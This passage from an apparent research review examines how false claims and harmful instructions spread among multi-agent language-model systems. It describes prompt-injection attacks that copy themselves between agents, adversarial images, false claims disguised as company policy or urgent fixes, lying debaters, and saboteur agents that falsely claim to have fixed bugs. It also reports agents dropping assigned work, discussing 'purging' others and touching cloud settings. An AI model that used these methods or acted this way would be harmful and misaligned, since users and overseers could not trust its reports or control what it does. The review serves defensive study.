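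Xie and colleagues tested the small comparison model on claims that people had labelled, mostly from real agent conversations. It wrongly marked 2.3% of the unsupported claims as supported. GPT-4o-mini made this error on 20.5% of them, and a larger version of the comparison model made it on none. The published percentages imply that there were only 52 claims and that the small model marked five as supported, one of them wrongly, so its true error rate could be quite different.

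Even a low error rate matters in a long project. If each unsupported claim independently has a 2.3% chance of entering the record, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of 30 will get in.

For the final check of unknown claims, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a knowledge base they built themselves. A knowledge base made for a known set of tasks will probably cover the relevant facts better than one in ordinary use.

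A model from the same family as the agents may also overlook their mistakes, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes overlooked their own in the snowballing experiments. Those models are old, but a model checking its own answer still can't supply a fact it has wrong. The tests by Xie and colleagues don't measure this risk, because the researchers rather than the agents wrote the false claims.

### Checking numbers against documents

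A claim can be checked against a document without relying on a model's judgement. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested this kind of check on a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked that the report was consistent. After the researcher had finished, a program introduced 346 errors into the figures across 140 questions.

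In one example, the researcher's output gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, and the writer attributes the rise to supply disruptions. The reviewer, who has no access to the filings, approves the report because it is internally consistent.

Singh and Pawar compared three arrangements. The check was a simple program that matched numbers against reference figures, allowing a difference of 2%.

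| Arrangement (Singh and Pawar) | Errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| Check after the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| Check after every agent, with corrections passed on | 16.2% | 68.6% |

The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the errors, and all the checks together caught 76.9%. An error is easiest to find while it is still a single number that a program can look up in the filings. After the analyst has used that number, the program may find only a percentage that doesn't appear there.

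But the comparison is not quite fair to the late check. It came after the last agent, so no agent remained to correct the errors it flagged, and it could hardly have lowered the number that survived. In a separate test, a similar program found 67.1% of the errors in the final report, compared with 91.9% in the researcher's output. A late check that sent the report back for correction would probably have done much better than 58.4%.

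The reference figures came from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with expert answers. A company using such a system would have the filings but no answer key, so its check would first have to find the right figure. With the key, only one of the program's 266 interventions rejected a correct value. A bigger problem was that in 87 cases the wrong number disappeared but the next agent did not use the right one, which left a gap in the report.

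Models asked to spot the same errors without any documents did worse. GPT-4o found 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output and 50.9% of those in the final report. The best of the five models tested, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0% in the researcher's output. Without documents, a model can judge only whether a figure is plausible, and a cost of $71.2 billion is plausible for Boeing.

### Checking what an agent did

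Agents also make claims about their own work, such as "the tests passed" or "a manager approved this refund". These can be checked against a log, though not against an encyclopedia. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol in which each such claim comes with entries from a log that the agent can't edit.

A separate service records an agent's actions and signs its messages. The recipient's software can mark a claim about test results as proven if a trusted program runs the tests and reports the result directly. If the agent runs the tests itself, the log contains only its own report, so the software marks the claim as unproven. The software marks a claim as failed if it is malformed or the records contradict it.

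Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies. It rejected 626 of the lies, accepted 76 with a warning that they were unproven, and accepted the other ten as true. A standard protocol for messages between agents, which does not check such claims, accepted all 712.

All ten accepted lies relied on old evidence. The tests had passed, then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. The log entry was correct, but it no longer described the current code. A confirmed record can therefore mislead, although a rule requiring a new test after every change would catch these lies.

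The protocol works only if the recording service is honest, and it covers only some kinds of claims. A log can show that an agent opened a web page about the Bourne shell, but not that the page was right about who wrote Bash.

### Asking for details and running the code

Some false statements begin as guesses. An agent that gets a vague instruction may invent the missing detail, and the next agent treats it as fact. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a defence called communicative dehallucination in a simulated software company made up of GPT-3.5 agents. Before answering, an agent could ask the one instructing it for specifics, such as the exact name of a software library.

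Without this step, the share of programs with no unfinished sections fell from 56% to 47%, the share that ran fell from 88% to 84%, and the overall quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.31. These results are now old, and the measures mainly show whether the code was complete and would run. They provide little evidence about whether it contained false claims.

The method doesn't check answers against an outside source. Both agents run on the same model, so the one answering may make up the library's name just as readily as the one asking. Asking helps when the other agent has the missing information, or when the agents only need to agree on a choice.

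ChatDev also had an outside check, because its testing agents ran the programs and read the error messages. The share of programs that ran rose from 81% before this stage to 88% after it. The most common error was a missing software module, which a model can easily overlook but Python reports at once. But running the code can't show that it does the right thing, since a program that reads an outdated data source may run without errors.

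### Passing on uncertainty

When no outside source is available, a recipient might still benefit from knowing how sure the sender was. Models usually sound confident whether they are right or wrong, so *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) measured uncertainty from the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. It calculated the entropy of these probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain, and averaged it over the whole answer. The entropy is 0.69 if the model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%.

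They tried two ways to pass the result to other agents. The first added a confidence score from 1 to 10 beside each answer. The second changed the recipient's attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. It divided the weights on each agent's answer by that agent's uncertainty, then rescaled them to keep the total the same. For example, if two answers each have a weight of 0.20 and uncertainties of 0.5 and 1, their new weights are about 0.27 and 0.13.

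The attention method raised average accuracy only slightly, from 53% to 55% in debates among three copies of Mistral-7B and from 63% to 64% with Llama 3 8B. When Yoffe and colleagues replaced the uncertainty measure with a perfect one that used the answer key, the same method reached 67% with Mistral and 72% with Llama. The agents could therefore use good confidence signals, but their real signals were poor. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the entropy measure rated the right one as more certain only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

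The only check on an answer here is the model that wrote it. If that model learned a false claim from its training data, it may repeat the claim with great certainty, and all its copies will do the same. The attention method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers of closed models don't usually provide. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) still uses the simpler version, adding scores based on token probabilities to the agents' prompts.

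### Limiting an unreliable agent's influence

Jamshidi combined checks on claims with controls on the agents that make them. After each round, a checker estimates *H*, the share of an agent's claims that are hallucinations. The agent's vote then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ*H*), where λ sets the size of the penalty. With a λ of 5, the vote has a weight of 0.8 if 5% of the agent's claims are hallucinations and 0.5 if 20% are. If *H* exceeds a limit, the program switches the agent off.

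The table shows the results with compromised agents or a corrupted checker.

| Defence (Jamshidi) | Hallucinated claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 81.2% |
| Weights only | 9.7% | 83.6% |
| Switching agents off only | 10.4% | 82.9% |
| Checking claims only | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| All three | 7.2% | 86.7% |

Checking claims helped most. The full defence used about 10% more tokens than no defence. It used fewer than checking alone because switched-off agents write nothing. A stricter limit reduced hallucinated claims to 6.1% but switched off almost two of the six agents on average, and accuracy fell to 84.1%.

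The program also decides at random whether to deliver each message, with better odds if the sender is confident and the two agents already agree. This rule seems risky because GPT-5.3, the least accurate of the three models, was also the most overconfident, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 78%. The rule also makes corrections less likely to arrive, since an agent correcting a mistake disagrees with the agent that made it.

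Two of the defence's three parts, the weights and the switching-off, depend on the checker's verdicts. When Jamshidi changed 30% of those verdicts at random, 11.9% of claims were hallucinations, and the defence lost all its benefit. The real checker did better, agreeing with human judges on 92.7% of 1,000 claims, but its mistakes may not be random. If it repeatedly approved the same popular misconception, it would also raise the standing of the agents that repeated it.

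Jamshidi calls the check external but does not make clear where its evidence comes from, and leaves a document-retrieving checker for future work. That makes it hard to predict how well the defence would work on other questions.

### A proposal to audit changes of belief

A filter can stop a claim in a message, but an agent may also store a claim and act on it much later. In *Auditable Belief Updates*, Li and colleagues proposed that agents keep an explicit record of what they treat as true. Each entry would include how strongly the agent holds the belief, how uncertain it is, what evidence supports it, how reliable the source is, and how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" would block a large change to a belief if the change had little evidence behind it and relied on such a vulnerability.

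The proposal would also deal with false agreement by scaling other agents' influence on a belief by a number between 0 and 1. The number would be low if the agents' sources were not independent, their evidence was weak, they seemed to be coordinating, or they all belonged to one cluster.

However, independence is hard to measure. Two agents may cite different web pages that both copied a third, or may have learned the same error in training. The record could also correctly trace a false belief to a document that is itself false. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can plant such documents, and that an extra layer of checks may accumulate errors or block harmless updates.

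The evidence so far is preliminary. Li and colleagues simulated two kinds of manipulation, but they chose the rules by which beliefs changed. They also tested a prototype of the defence on 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text. A language model judged 67.9% of the responses unsafe without the defence and 8.2% with it. The prototype wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 tests of attacks through tools and memory, agents chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time without the defence and never with it. Neither set of tests measured whether a false belief spread from one agent to another.

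## How much damage can one lying participant do?

An honest agent may drop a false claim when another agent corrects it, but a liar keeps repeating it and can choose the wording most likely to convince the others. Yang and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the system. Outsiders control only material that the agents may read, such as a web page, and users send requests. Members, who include lying participants, control one or more of the agents. Infrastructure attackers control something the agents share, such as the program that routes their messages.

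A lying participant can harm a group's decision by voting for a wrong answer and by persuading honest agents to do the same. We can calculate the effect of its own vote, but we need experiments to measure how much it sways the other agents.

### The liar's vote

Suppose seven agents vote on a question with two possible answers. Each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and a liar always votes for the wrong answer. The right answer needs four votes to win, all from honest agents.

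| Liars | Honest agents | Honest agents who must be right | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | at least 4 | 97% |
| 1 | 6 | at least 4 | 90% |
| 2 | 5 | at least 4 | 74% |
| 3 | 4 | all 4 | 41% |
| 4 | 3 | impossible | 0% |

With three liars, all four honest agents have to be right, and the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Two liars are enough to make the group less reliable than one honest agent alone. A liar also does more harm than a missing agent, since six honest agents breaking ties by coin toss would be right 94% of the time.

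In a large group, the damage depends on the share of liars. If honest agents are right 80% of the time and a share *f* of all agents lie, right answers make up 0.8(1 − *f*) of the votes on average, which is more than half as long as *f* is below 37.5%. A very large group will almost always be right below that limit and almost always wrong above it. If honest agents are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to about 16.7%.

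One liar among a hundred agents should therefore have little effect on a vote. But an attacker who can add agents can cast many votes. Yang and colleagues point out that a limit on the share of malicious members is of little use unless the system controls who can join.

The calculation also assumes that honest agents make independent mistakes. If they are copies of one model, a liar can tip the vote by supporting an error that several of them already share. Having more than two options helps the group, because honest agents who make mistakes may choose different wrong answers.

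### When the liar also persuades

Now suppose that one liar's arguments lower each honest agent's accuracy from 80% to 70%. The group of seven is then right 74% of the time, the same as with two liars who vote but don't argue. If the honest agents' accuracy falls to 60%, the group is right only 54% of the time.

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in debates among three agents. They gave one agent a wrong answer, told it to convince the other two, and reminded it after each round to keep that answer. The agents debated for three rounds and took a majority vote.

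One question was why programs written in C are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Both honest agents correctly answered that some of the language's standard functions don't check the length of text. The adversary argued for an option about external memory. After one exchange, one honest agent switched, on the grounds that the adversary's answer was more general. Together with the adversary's own vote, that one switch was enough for a majority.

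Adding an adversary lowered the accuracy of the final vote by 10% to almost 40%. That vote includes the adversary's own, which has a large effect in a group of three. On a two-option question with honest agents who are right 80% of the time, one liar would cut the group's accuracy from 90% to 64% without persuading anyone.

Amayuelas and colleagues studied persuasion by comparing the first round with the last. The adversary votes in both, but the other agents haven't read its arguments in the first. The researchers also measured how much more often the other agents gave the adversary's answer by the end. The table shows both changes, in percentage points, for two of the four test sets.

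| Model (Amayuelas and colleagues) | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: agreement with adversary | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: agreement with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 | +27.5 | −25.6 | +40.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 | +39.1 | −12.2 | +32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 | +20.0 | −9.2 | +17.7 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −8.6 | +9.8 | −16.6 | +19.4 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −10.0 | +2.6 | −10.4 |

Four of the five models came to agree more with the adversary, and the results on medical and legal questions were similar. GPT-4o, the strongest model at the time, came to agree with it less on all four test sets. Its accuracy still fell by six points on MMLU, so something other than agreement with the adversary must have caused that loss. Debate can lower accuracy even when every participant is honest, and the comparison between rounds does not separate this effect from the adversary's.

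The adversary and its targets also appear to have run on the same model in each test. The GPT-4o targets may have resisted because they were hard to persuade or because the GPT-4o adversary was bad at arguing for something false. The results don't show what a strong adversary would do to weaker agents.

Extending debates to as many as nine rounds did not help, as agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not go back to the right one. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much from round to round as that of smaller groups. One would expect this if extra members dilute the liar's vote but can each still be persuaded.

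Amayuelas and colleagues also tested two ways of helping the adversary. In the first, called best-of-N, the adversary wrote several arguments at each step and a second model picked the most convincing one. This lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about seven points more than the unaided adversary had, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The second was to give the adversary background reading on the question, which had a smaller effect and made the GPT-3.5 adversary slightly less successful.

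Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues found much the same in *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026). One agent that argued coherently and confidently for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably protect the group. Unlike Amayuelas and colleagues, they found that looking up documents strengthened the attack, even when the documents matched the question poorly. They suggest that such documents make a bad argument look more credible.

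An agent can be persuasive without being right even when nobody is lying. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated which diseases were shown in photographs of plants. Grok 4.20 was among the least accurate of the three and changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL changed its verdict 324 times and gave Grok's reasoning as the reason. An adversary ordered never to give way behaves similarly.

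### Which teams lose least

Many teams divide a job between them instead of voting, and a bad member can spoil the part that the others depend on. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six such systems by making one agent in each faulty.

They did this in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would still do its job but add subtle errors. In the second, a program intercepted the agent's messages and, by default, replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The other agents were not told about either change.

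Each system had one of three structures. Linear teams are chains. In flat teams, the agents talk back and forth as equals. In hierarchical teams, one agent oversees others that also talk to each other, as the judge does in the debates designed by Liang and colleagues. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four tasks: programming, maths, translation and judging which of two texts is better.

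| Structure (Huang, Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-4o, no faulty agent | GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | GPT-4o, inserted errors | Average loss, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 points |
| Flat | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 points |

Hierarchical teams also lost the least with Llama 3.1 70B, though their losses were larger, at 9 points with rewritten instructions and 20 points with inserted errors.

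Huang, Zhou and colleagues think the hierarchical teams did well because the agent at the top saw several attempts at the same task. If so, the extra attempts may matter more than the hierarchy. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the answer, and no other agent wrote an alternative.

In the main tests, the faulty agent was also never the one at the top, where faults did more damage. In CAMEL, where one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out, the programming score was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the other was. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. The differences are small, but they agree with the finding by Xie and colleagues that errors spread further from a hub than from the edge.

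Averaged over all six systems, GPT-4o scored 65.8 with no faulty agent. With one, it scored 50.3 or 57.2, depending on the method, while a single honest agent scored 60.5. One bad member therefore cost these teams more than they had gained by working together. (Letting the other agents challenge or inspect its messages recovered much of the loss in the two systems where the researchers tried it.)

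### What kind of error does the most harm?

Scores fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points. They fell by 9.9 points in maths, 5.4 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation. One wrong line can stop a whole program from working, but a translation with one bad phrase still gets most of its marks.

The damage also grows as the agent makes errors more often. With GPT-3.5, the average programming score fell from 64.7 without errors to 60.6 when a fifth of the faulty agent's messages contained errors, 47.5 when three fifths did, and 39.1 when all did.

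Syntax errors did less harm than errors that let the code run but made it do the wrong thing, such as starting a loop at the wrong number. The score of Self-collaboration, a linear team that ran its code through a compiler, fell from 76.2 to 75.6 with inserted syntax errors, but to 40.9 with errors that changed what the code did.

A false description can also hide an error. In one case, an agent noticed a bug and asked for a correction. The faulty agent left the bug in place but added a comment claiming to have fixed it, and the other agent approved the code. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that such comments could mislead all six systems. The models seemed to trust the description more than the code.

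The more capable model was also the more harmful saboteur. Rewritten instructions lowered the teams' scores by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o. The GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of their orders to make errors once other agents asked for corrections, while the GPT-4o agents followed those orders more faithfully. Using a better model therefore does not automatically make a group safer, because it also makes the saboteur more effective.

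### Some errors helped

In several cases, a team did better with inserted errors than without them. The largest improvement was 12.1%, when GPT-3.5 agents judged texts using Liang and colleagues' debate. The largest with GPT-4o was 4.2%, in programming, using the same debate. These were the best of many combinations, and the text-judging test had only 80 items, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

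But the transcripts suggest two ways in which an error could help. First, an obvious mistake can prompt a check that also finds a less obvious one. In one example, an agent wrote a Fibonacci program that gave the wrong first number. The researchers' program then inserted a second error nearby. The other agent noticed only the inserted error and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both.

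An error can also restart a debate that has stalled because identical models keep repeating the same points, as the mistaken objection did in the problem about Alice's walk up the hill.

Almost all of these improvements came from errors inserted by a program. An agent with rewritten instructions tried to hide its errors, which gave the other agents less reason to check. When a fifth of the messages contained errors, three of the six systems scored slightly higher with 60% of the lines wrong than with 40%, probably because the other agents noticed the problem. A competent liar would avoid such obvious mistakes, so this effect offers little protection against one.

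### Policies and urgent fixes

How a false claim is presented can matter more than its content. Xie and colleagues found that false claims succeeded far more often when disguised as company policy or urgent security fixes than when stated plainly.

Both disguises succeeded in most or nearly all runs in five of the six frameworks, and in roughly a third to a half of runs in the sixth, CrewAI. LangGraph has the same star shape as CrewAI, but the disguises succeeded there almost every time, so a group's resistance depends on how its software handles messages as well as on who reads whom.

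An agent at work has good reason to follow company policy, and these agents had no obvious way to check whether the policy was real. They mistakenly accepted a claim of authority from a source that had none. The attackers in this test could only send messages, and a member of the group might find it even easier to sound official.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with what had actually persuaded people. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to how closely an argument matched the topic, and less to novelty and emotion. A false policy about the task looks credible and closely matches the topic. The urgent fix may also have worked because it looked official rather than because it was alarming. However, the comparison covered single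 arguments, not messages between agents.

### Misleading a group with true statements

A liar can mislead others using only true statements. Suppose ten facts bear on whether one event caused another. Three of them each double the odds that it did, and seven each halve them. A reader who starts at even odds will end at 16 to 1 against after reading all ten, but at 8 to 1 in favour after reading only the first three. The reader who sees only those three goes wrong by assuming that nobody chose them for their effect.

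Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lying with Truths*, using social media posts about six news events, including the 2014 Ottawa shooting and the 2015 Germanwings crash. Each event had produced false or unconfirmed rumours. The attackers tried to make other agents believe a rumour using only true posts.

The attackers were a team of agents. A writer built a story out of true posts and was allowed to use vague wording. An editor split the story into pieces and chose their order. A director judged whether the result was convincing and rejected anything false. Several fake accounts then published the pieces. The targets were analyst agents, which read the posts and answered questions about what had happened.

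On average, the analysts accepted the rumour 74.4% of the time with closed models and 70.6% with open-weight ones. Claude 3 Haiku accepted it 91.5% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest Claude model tested, accepted it 42.4% of the time. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the smallest model accepted it more often (85.5%) than the largest (65.9%).

Among the open models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted the rumours 67.1% of the time, while a similar-sized version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning accepted them 79.2% of the time. Telling two models to think step by step also slightly raised their acceptance rate on one event. Hu and colleagues concluded that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable, because such models do more to connect unrelated facts. The closed models showed the opposite pattern, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on what else a model has learned.

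The analysts' conclusions then misled others. Hu and colleagues passed the reports of several analysts either to a majority vote or to a judge that could also see the original posts. Both the vote and the judge accepted the rumour more than 60% of the time, though the judge did slightly better.

The analysts worked separately, so their agreement could look like independent confirmation, but they had all read the same selected posts. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate the evidence when agents share their sources, and this is a clear case. A filter that checks claims one at a time would not help much either, because every post would pass and the analysts would still lack the posts that the attackers had left out.

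On posts about the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the full team succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single agent doing the whole job. The headline figures therefore measure a coordinated campaign with many accounts, and the lower figure is a better guide to the damage one liar can do. Even the lower figure may be partly due to the rumours themselves, because rumours that spread widely in real life were presumably plausible to begin with.

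### Can current models spot a liar?

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of more recent ones, including Claude Mythos 5. A listener agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scouts, each covering part of the facts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

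The scouts' reports overlapped, which gave the listener a way to find the liar. Suppose three scouts report the speed of traffic on the same road, and two say 50 while the third says 20. One disagreement might be an honest mistake, but if the same scout disagrees with the others again on the next road, the listener has good reason to ignore it from then on.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, and the other excludes a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to an ideal listener's results.

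As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. Guessing between the two routes would score 50%. One unreliable source in four therefore removed much of the value of the other three for the weaker models, but did little extra harm to the strongest one.

This test leaves out both effects that make a liar dangerous in a debate. The listener decided alone, so the liar had no vote. The scouts followed a script, so the liar could not argue, claim authority or answer the listener's doubts. The test measures whether a model detects contradictions and acts on them, but a model that does this well might still be swayed by a persuasive opponent.

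The task was also easier because only one scout lied. If two scouts had told the same lie, a rule that excludes anyone contradicted by two others could have excluded an honest scout.

Anthropic concluded that all of its models understand in the abstract that sources can have their own motives and that agreement is not proof, but that they don't tend to act on that knowledge unless prompted. That would also explain why an official-looking message works so well on agents that could say, if asked, why they shouldn't trust it.

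## Can harmful behaviour spread from one model to another?

An attacker may try to make other agents do something harmful and spread the attack, whereas a liar in a debate tries to make them believe something false. An honest agent first reads a harmful instruction, for instance in an email that contains a prompt injection. It acts on the instruction, then repeats it in a message, a shared file or its own memory, where another agent reads it.

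A false belief spreads more easily than a harmful instruction, because an agent only has to believe it. An agent that wrongly thinks Stephen Bourne wrote Bash will mention this in the ordinary course of its work. A harmful instruction spreads only if the agent follows it despite being trained to refuse such requests, and then copies it accurately. If each agent in a chain accepts a false claim 90% of the time, the claim has a 66% chance of getting through four links. If each agent follows a harmful instruction just as often, but copies it accurately in only 70% of those cases, the instruction has a 16% chance.

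Attackers may still need their instruction to pass from one agent to another, because the agent that reads outside material often can't do much damage itself. For example, one agent may open all the emails while only another has access to the customer database. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which honest specialists only have to forward an outsider's text for it to reach an agent with a privileged tool.

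### How quickly can an instruction spread?

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested chains of agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page containing a planted instruction, and the later ones planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The attack had two versions, one that copied itself from agent to agent and one that only had the first agent pass an order to the second.

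When every agent could read the whole message history, the self-copying version of the attack usually did better at spreading scams, malicious links and misinformation. Its success rate was about 14% higher with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the non-copying version rarely got past the second agent. But copying could also make an attack less effective. Stealing data required at least three agents with different jobs to cooperate, and in larger groups with a shared history the non-copying version did about 8% better.

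GPT-3.5 was harder to infect than GPT-4o, apparently because it made more mistakes. Lee and Tiwari's percentages seem to be shares of the self-copying attacks that failed. If so, GPT-4o ignored the instruction in 66% of its failed attacks, and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. Many of the other failures with GPT-3.5 were errors or incomplete copies. A more capable model may therefore be better at spreading an attack. GPT-4o was also a more effective saboteur than GPT-3.5 in the tests with faulty agents.

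In a second experiment, agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs, and one of them started out infected. The attack reached all 10 agents in a small town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in a larger one after about 10.7. The larger town had five times as many agents but took little more than twice as long, because each newly infected agent infected others.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated far larger groups. The agents used LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads images as well as text, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, half of the agents each picked an image from their album and asked another agent about it, and that agent saved the image. The attackers planted an image with small alterations that made agents likely to pick it and then produce a harmful sentence the attackers had chosen.

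With 256 agents and one initial carrier, about 94% of them had produced the sentence at least once by round 16, and nearly all had by round 24. More varied conversation slowed the spread only slightly. In a simulation of a million agents, the attack reached almost all of them within 27 to 31 rounds.

That largest run began with 1,024 carriers, not one. An agent can pass the image on only when it is asking the question, so at best the number of carriers grows by half in each round. Starting from a single agent would have added about 17 rounds. That is still very few for a million agents, and another 17 would be enough to go from a million to a billion. (Gu and colleagues put this last step at about 14 rounds, using a formula that treats time as continuous.)

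The software in this experiment saved the image automatically, so the agents did not have to be persuaded to copy it. When the researchers tried written instructions instead, they infected no agents. Agents could also carry the image without acting on it. In some failed attacks with smaller alterations, the image spread widely but the agents stopped producing the exact sentence.

### Why memory matters

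An instruction in a message affects an agent only while that message is in its prompt, but a memory system can put it back there later. In the simulated town, each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The planted instruction normally scored about 2 out of 10 for importance, and the infection died out after three turns. It spread through the whole town only when the attack also manipulated the rating.

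Shorter memories also slowed the attack in the image experiment. In round 16, between 78% and 90% of the agents were producing the harmful sentence when albums held ten images, compared with between 44% and 56% when albums held two. New images pushed the planted one out of the smaller albums sooner, but the attack kept spreading. It stops only if agents lose the image fast enough relative to how readily they pass it on, which is a version of the growth condition for false beliefs.

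A false belief can last in memory without any instruction to spread it. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, altered one model to give and argue for a wrong answer to a particular question, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton played football. This agent then chatted with four honest ones for three rounds. Some honest agents saved the chats in a searchable store and later answered the same question outside the chat.

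| Honest agents' model (Ju and colleagues) | Gave the false answer after the chat | Gave it later, using saved chats | Insulting version, after the chat | Insulting version, using saved chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42.3% | 40.5% | 15.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.4% | 40.4% | 15.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 50.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 20.8% |

Without these conversations, the models gave the false answers 1% to 1.5% of the time. The insulting version, in which Lofton was a beggar, spread less, probably because the models had learned in training to avoid such statements.

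The false answer kept spreading through the saved chats after the altered agent had gone. However, the chats included that agent's own messages as well as the honest agents' replies. Those messages may have persuaded later readers, so the result doesn't show that the honest agents could convince others of the false answer themselves.

### Copies that change on the way

A harmful instruction can also spread when agents rephrase it. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents and sent one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion. They never sent it directly to the manager, whose orders carry authority, or to the robot-operating agent, which would probably have followed it at once.

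Without defences, 23.3% of the runs ended in an explosion. The rate was 50% for GPT-4o mini and between 14% and 19% for the other four OpenAI models, with 36 runs per model. These models are now old. A more recent test, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), used 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system and reported a success rate of 31.2% without defences. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but the newer one suggests that the problem persists.

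Most of the spread in the laboratory came from reworded versions of the attack. In one run, the first agent told a colleague about an urgent job, the colleague told the manager, and the manager told the robot's operator to get ready and follow the agreed safety procedures. By then, the attack looked like an ordinary order from the operator's boss. A filter that searched for the original text would have missed it, and the operator had less reason than the first agent to be suspicious.

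### How well do newer models resist?

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads an agent to pass it on to others. They used an automated search to select messages that spread well. The agents then spread these ideas openly, by persuading one another.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One agent carried the idea and could only send messages. A harmless idea, concern for whales, spread among agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which stopped their assigned work to write software for translating whale calls. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

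Some infected Gemini agents wrote programs to spread the ideology through shared files, and some discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the service that holds the settings of its cloud server.

The second experiment tested whether an idea could persist through a long series of brief meetings. In each meeting, two agents exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written in files. The software put the contents of one file into the agent's standing instructions each time the agent started, and agents could edit this file themselves. The table shows the results for texts that asked agents to carry out a particular action, such as creating an advertisement or deleting a user's files.

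| Where the carrier kept the text (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Infected the next agent | Failed because the carrier did not spread it | Failed because the other agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Standing instructions, placed there by the agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent that had saved the text outside its standing instructions often overlooked it the next time it started. When the text was in those instructions, infection rates stayed fairly steady from one meeting to the next. At an infection rate of 55%, an attack would keep growing if each carrier met at least two new agents on average.

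Broader ideologies tended to change as they spread. A text about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and became a promise that each agent would take the next one seriously. A text about dependence on American technology became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. The changed versions spread just as well, so counting infections alone would have overstated how much of the attacker's goal survived. Texts that had agents copy them word for word changed less.

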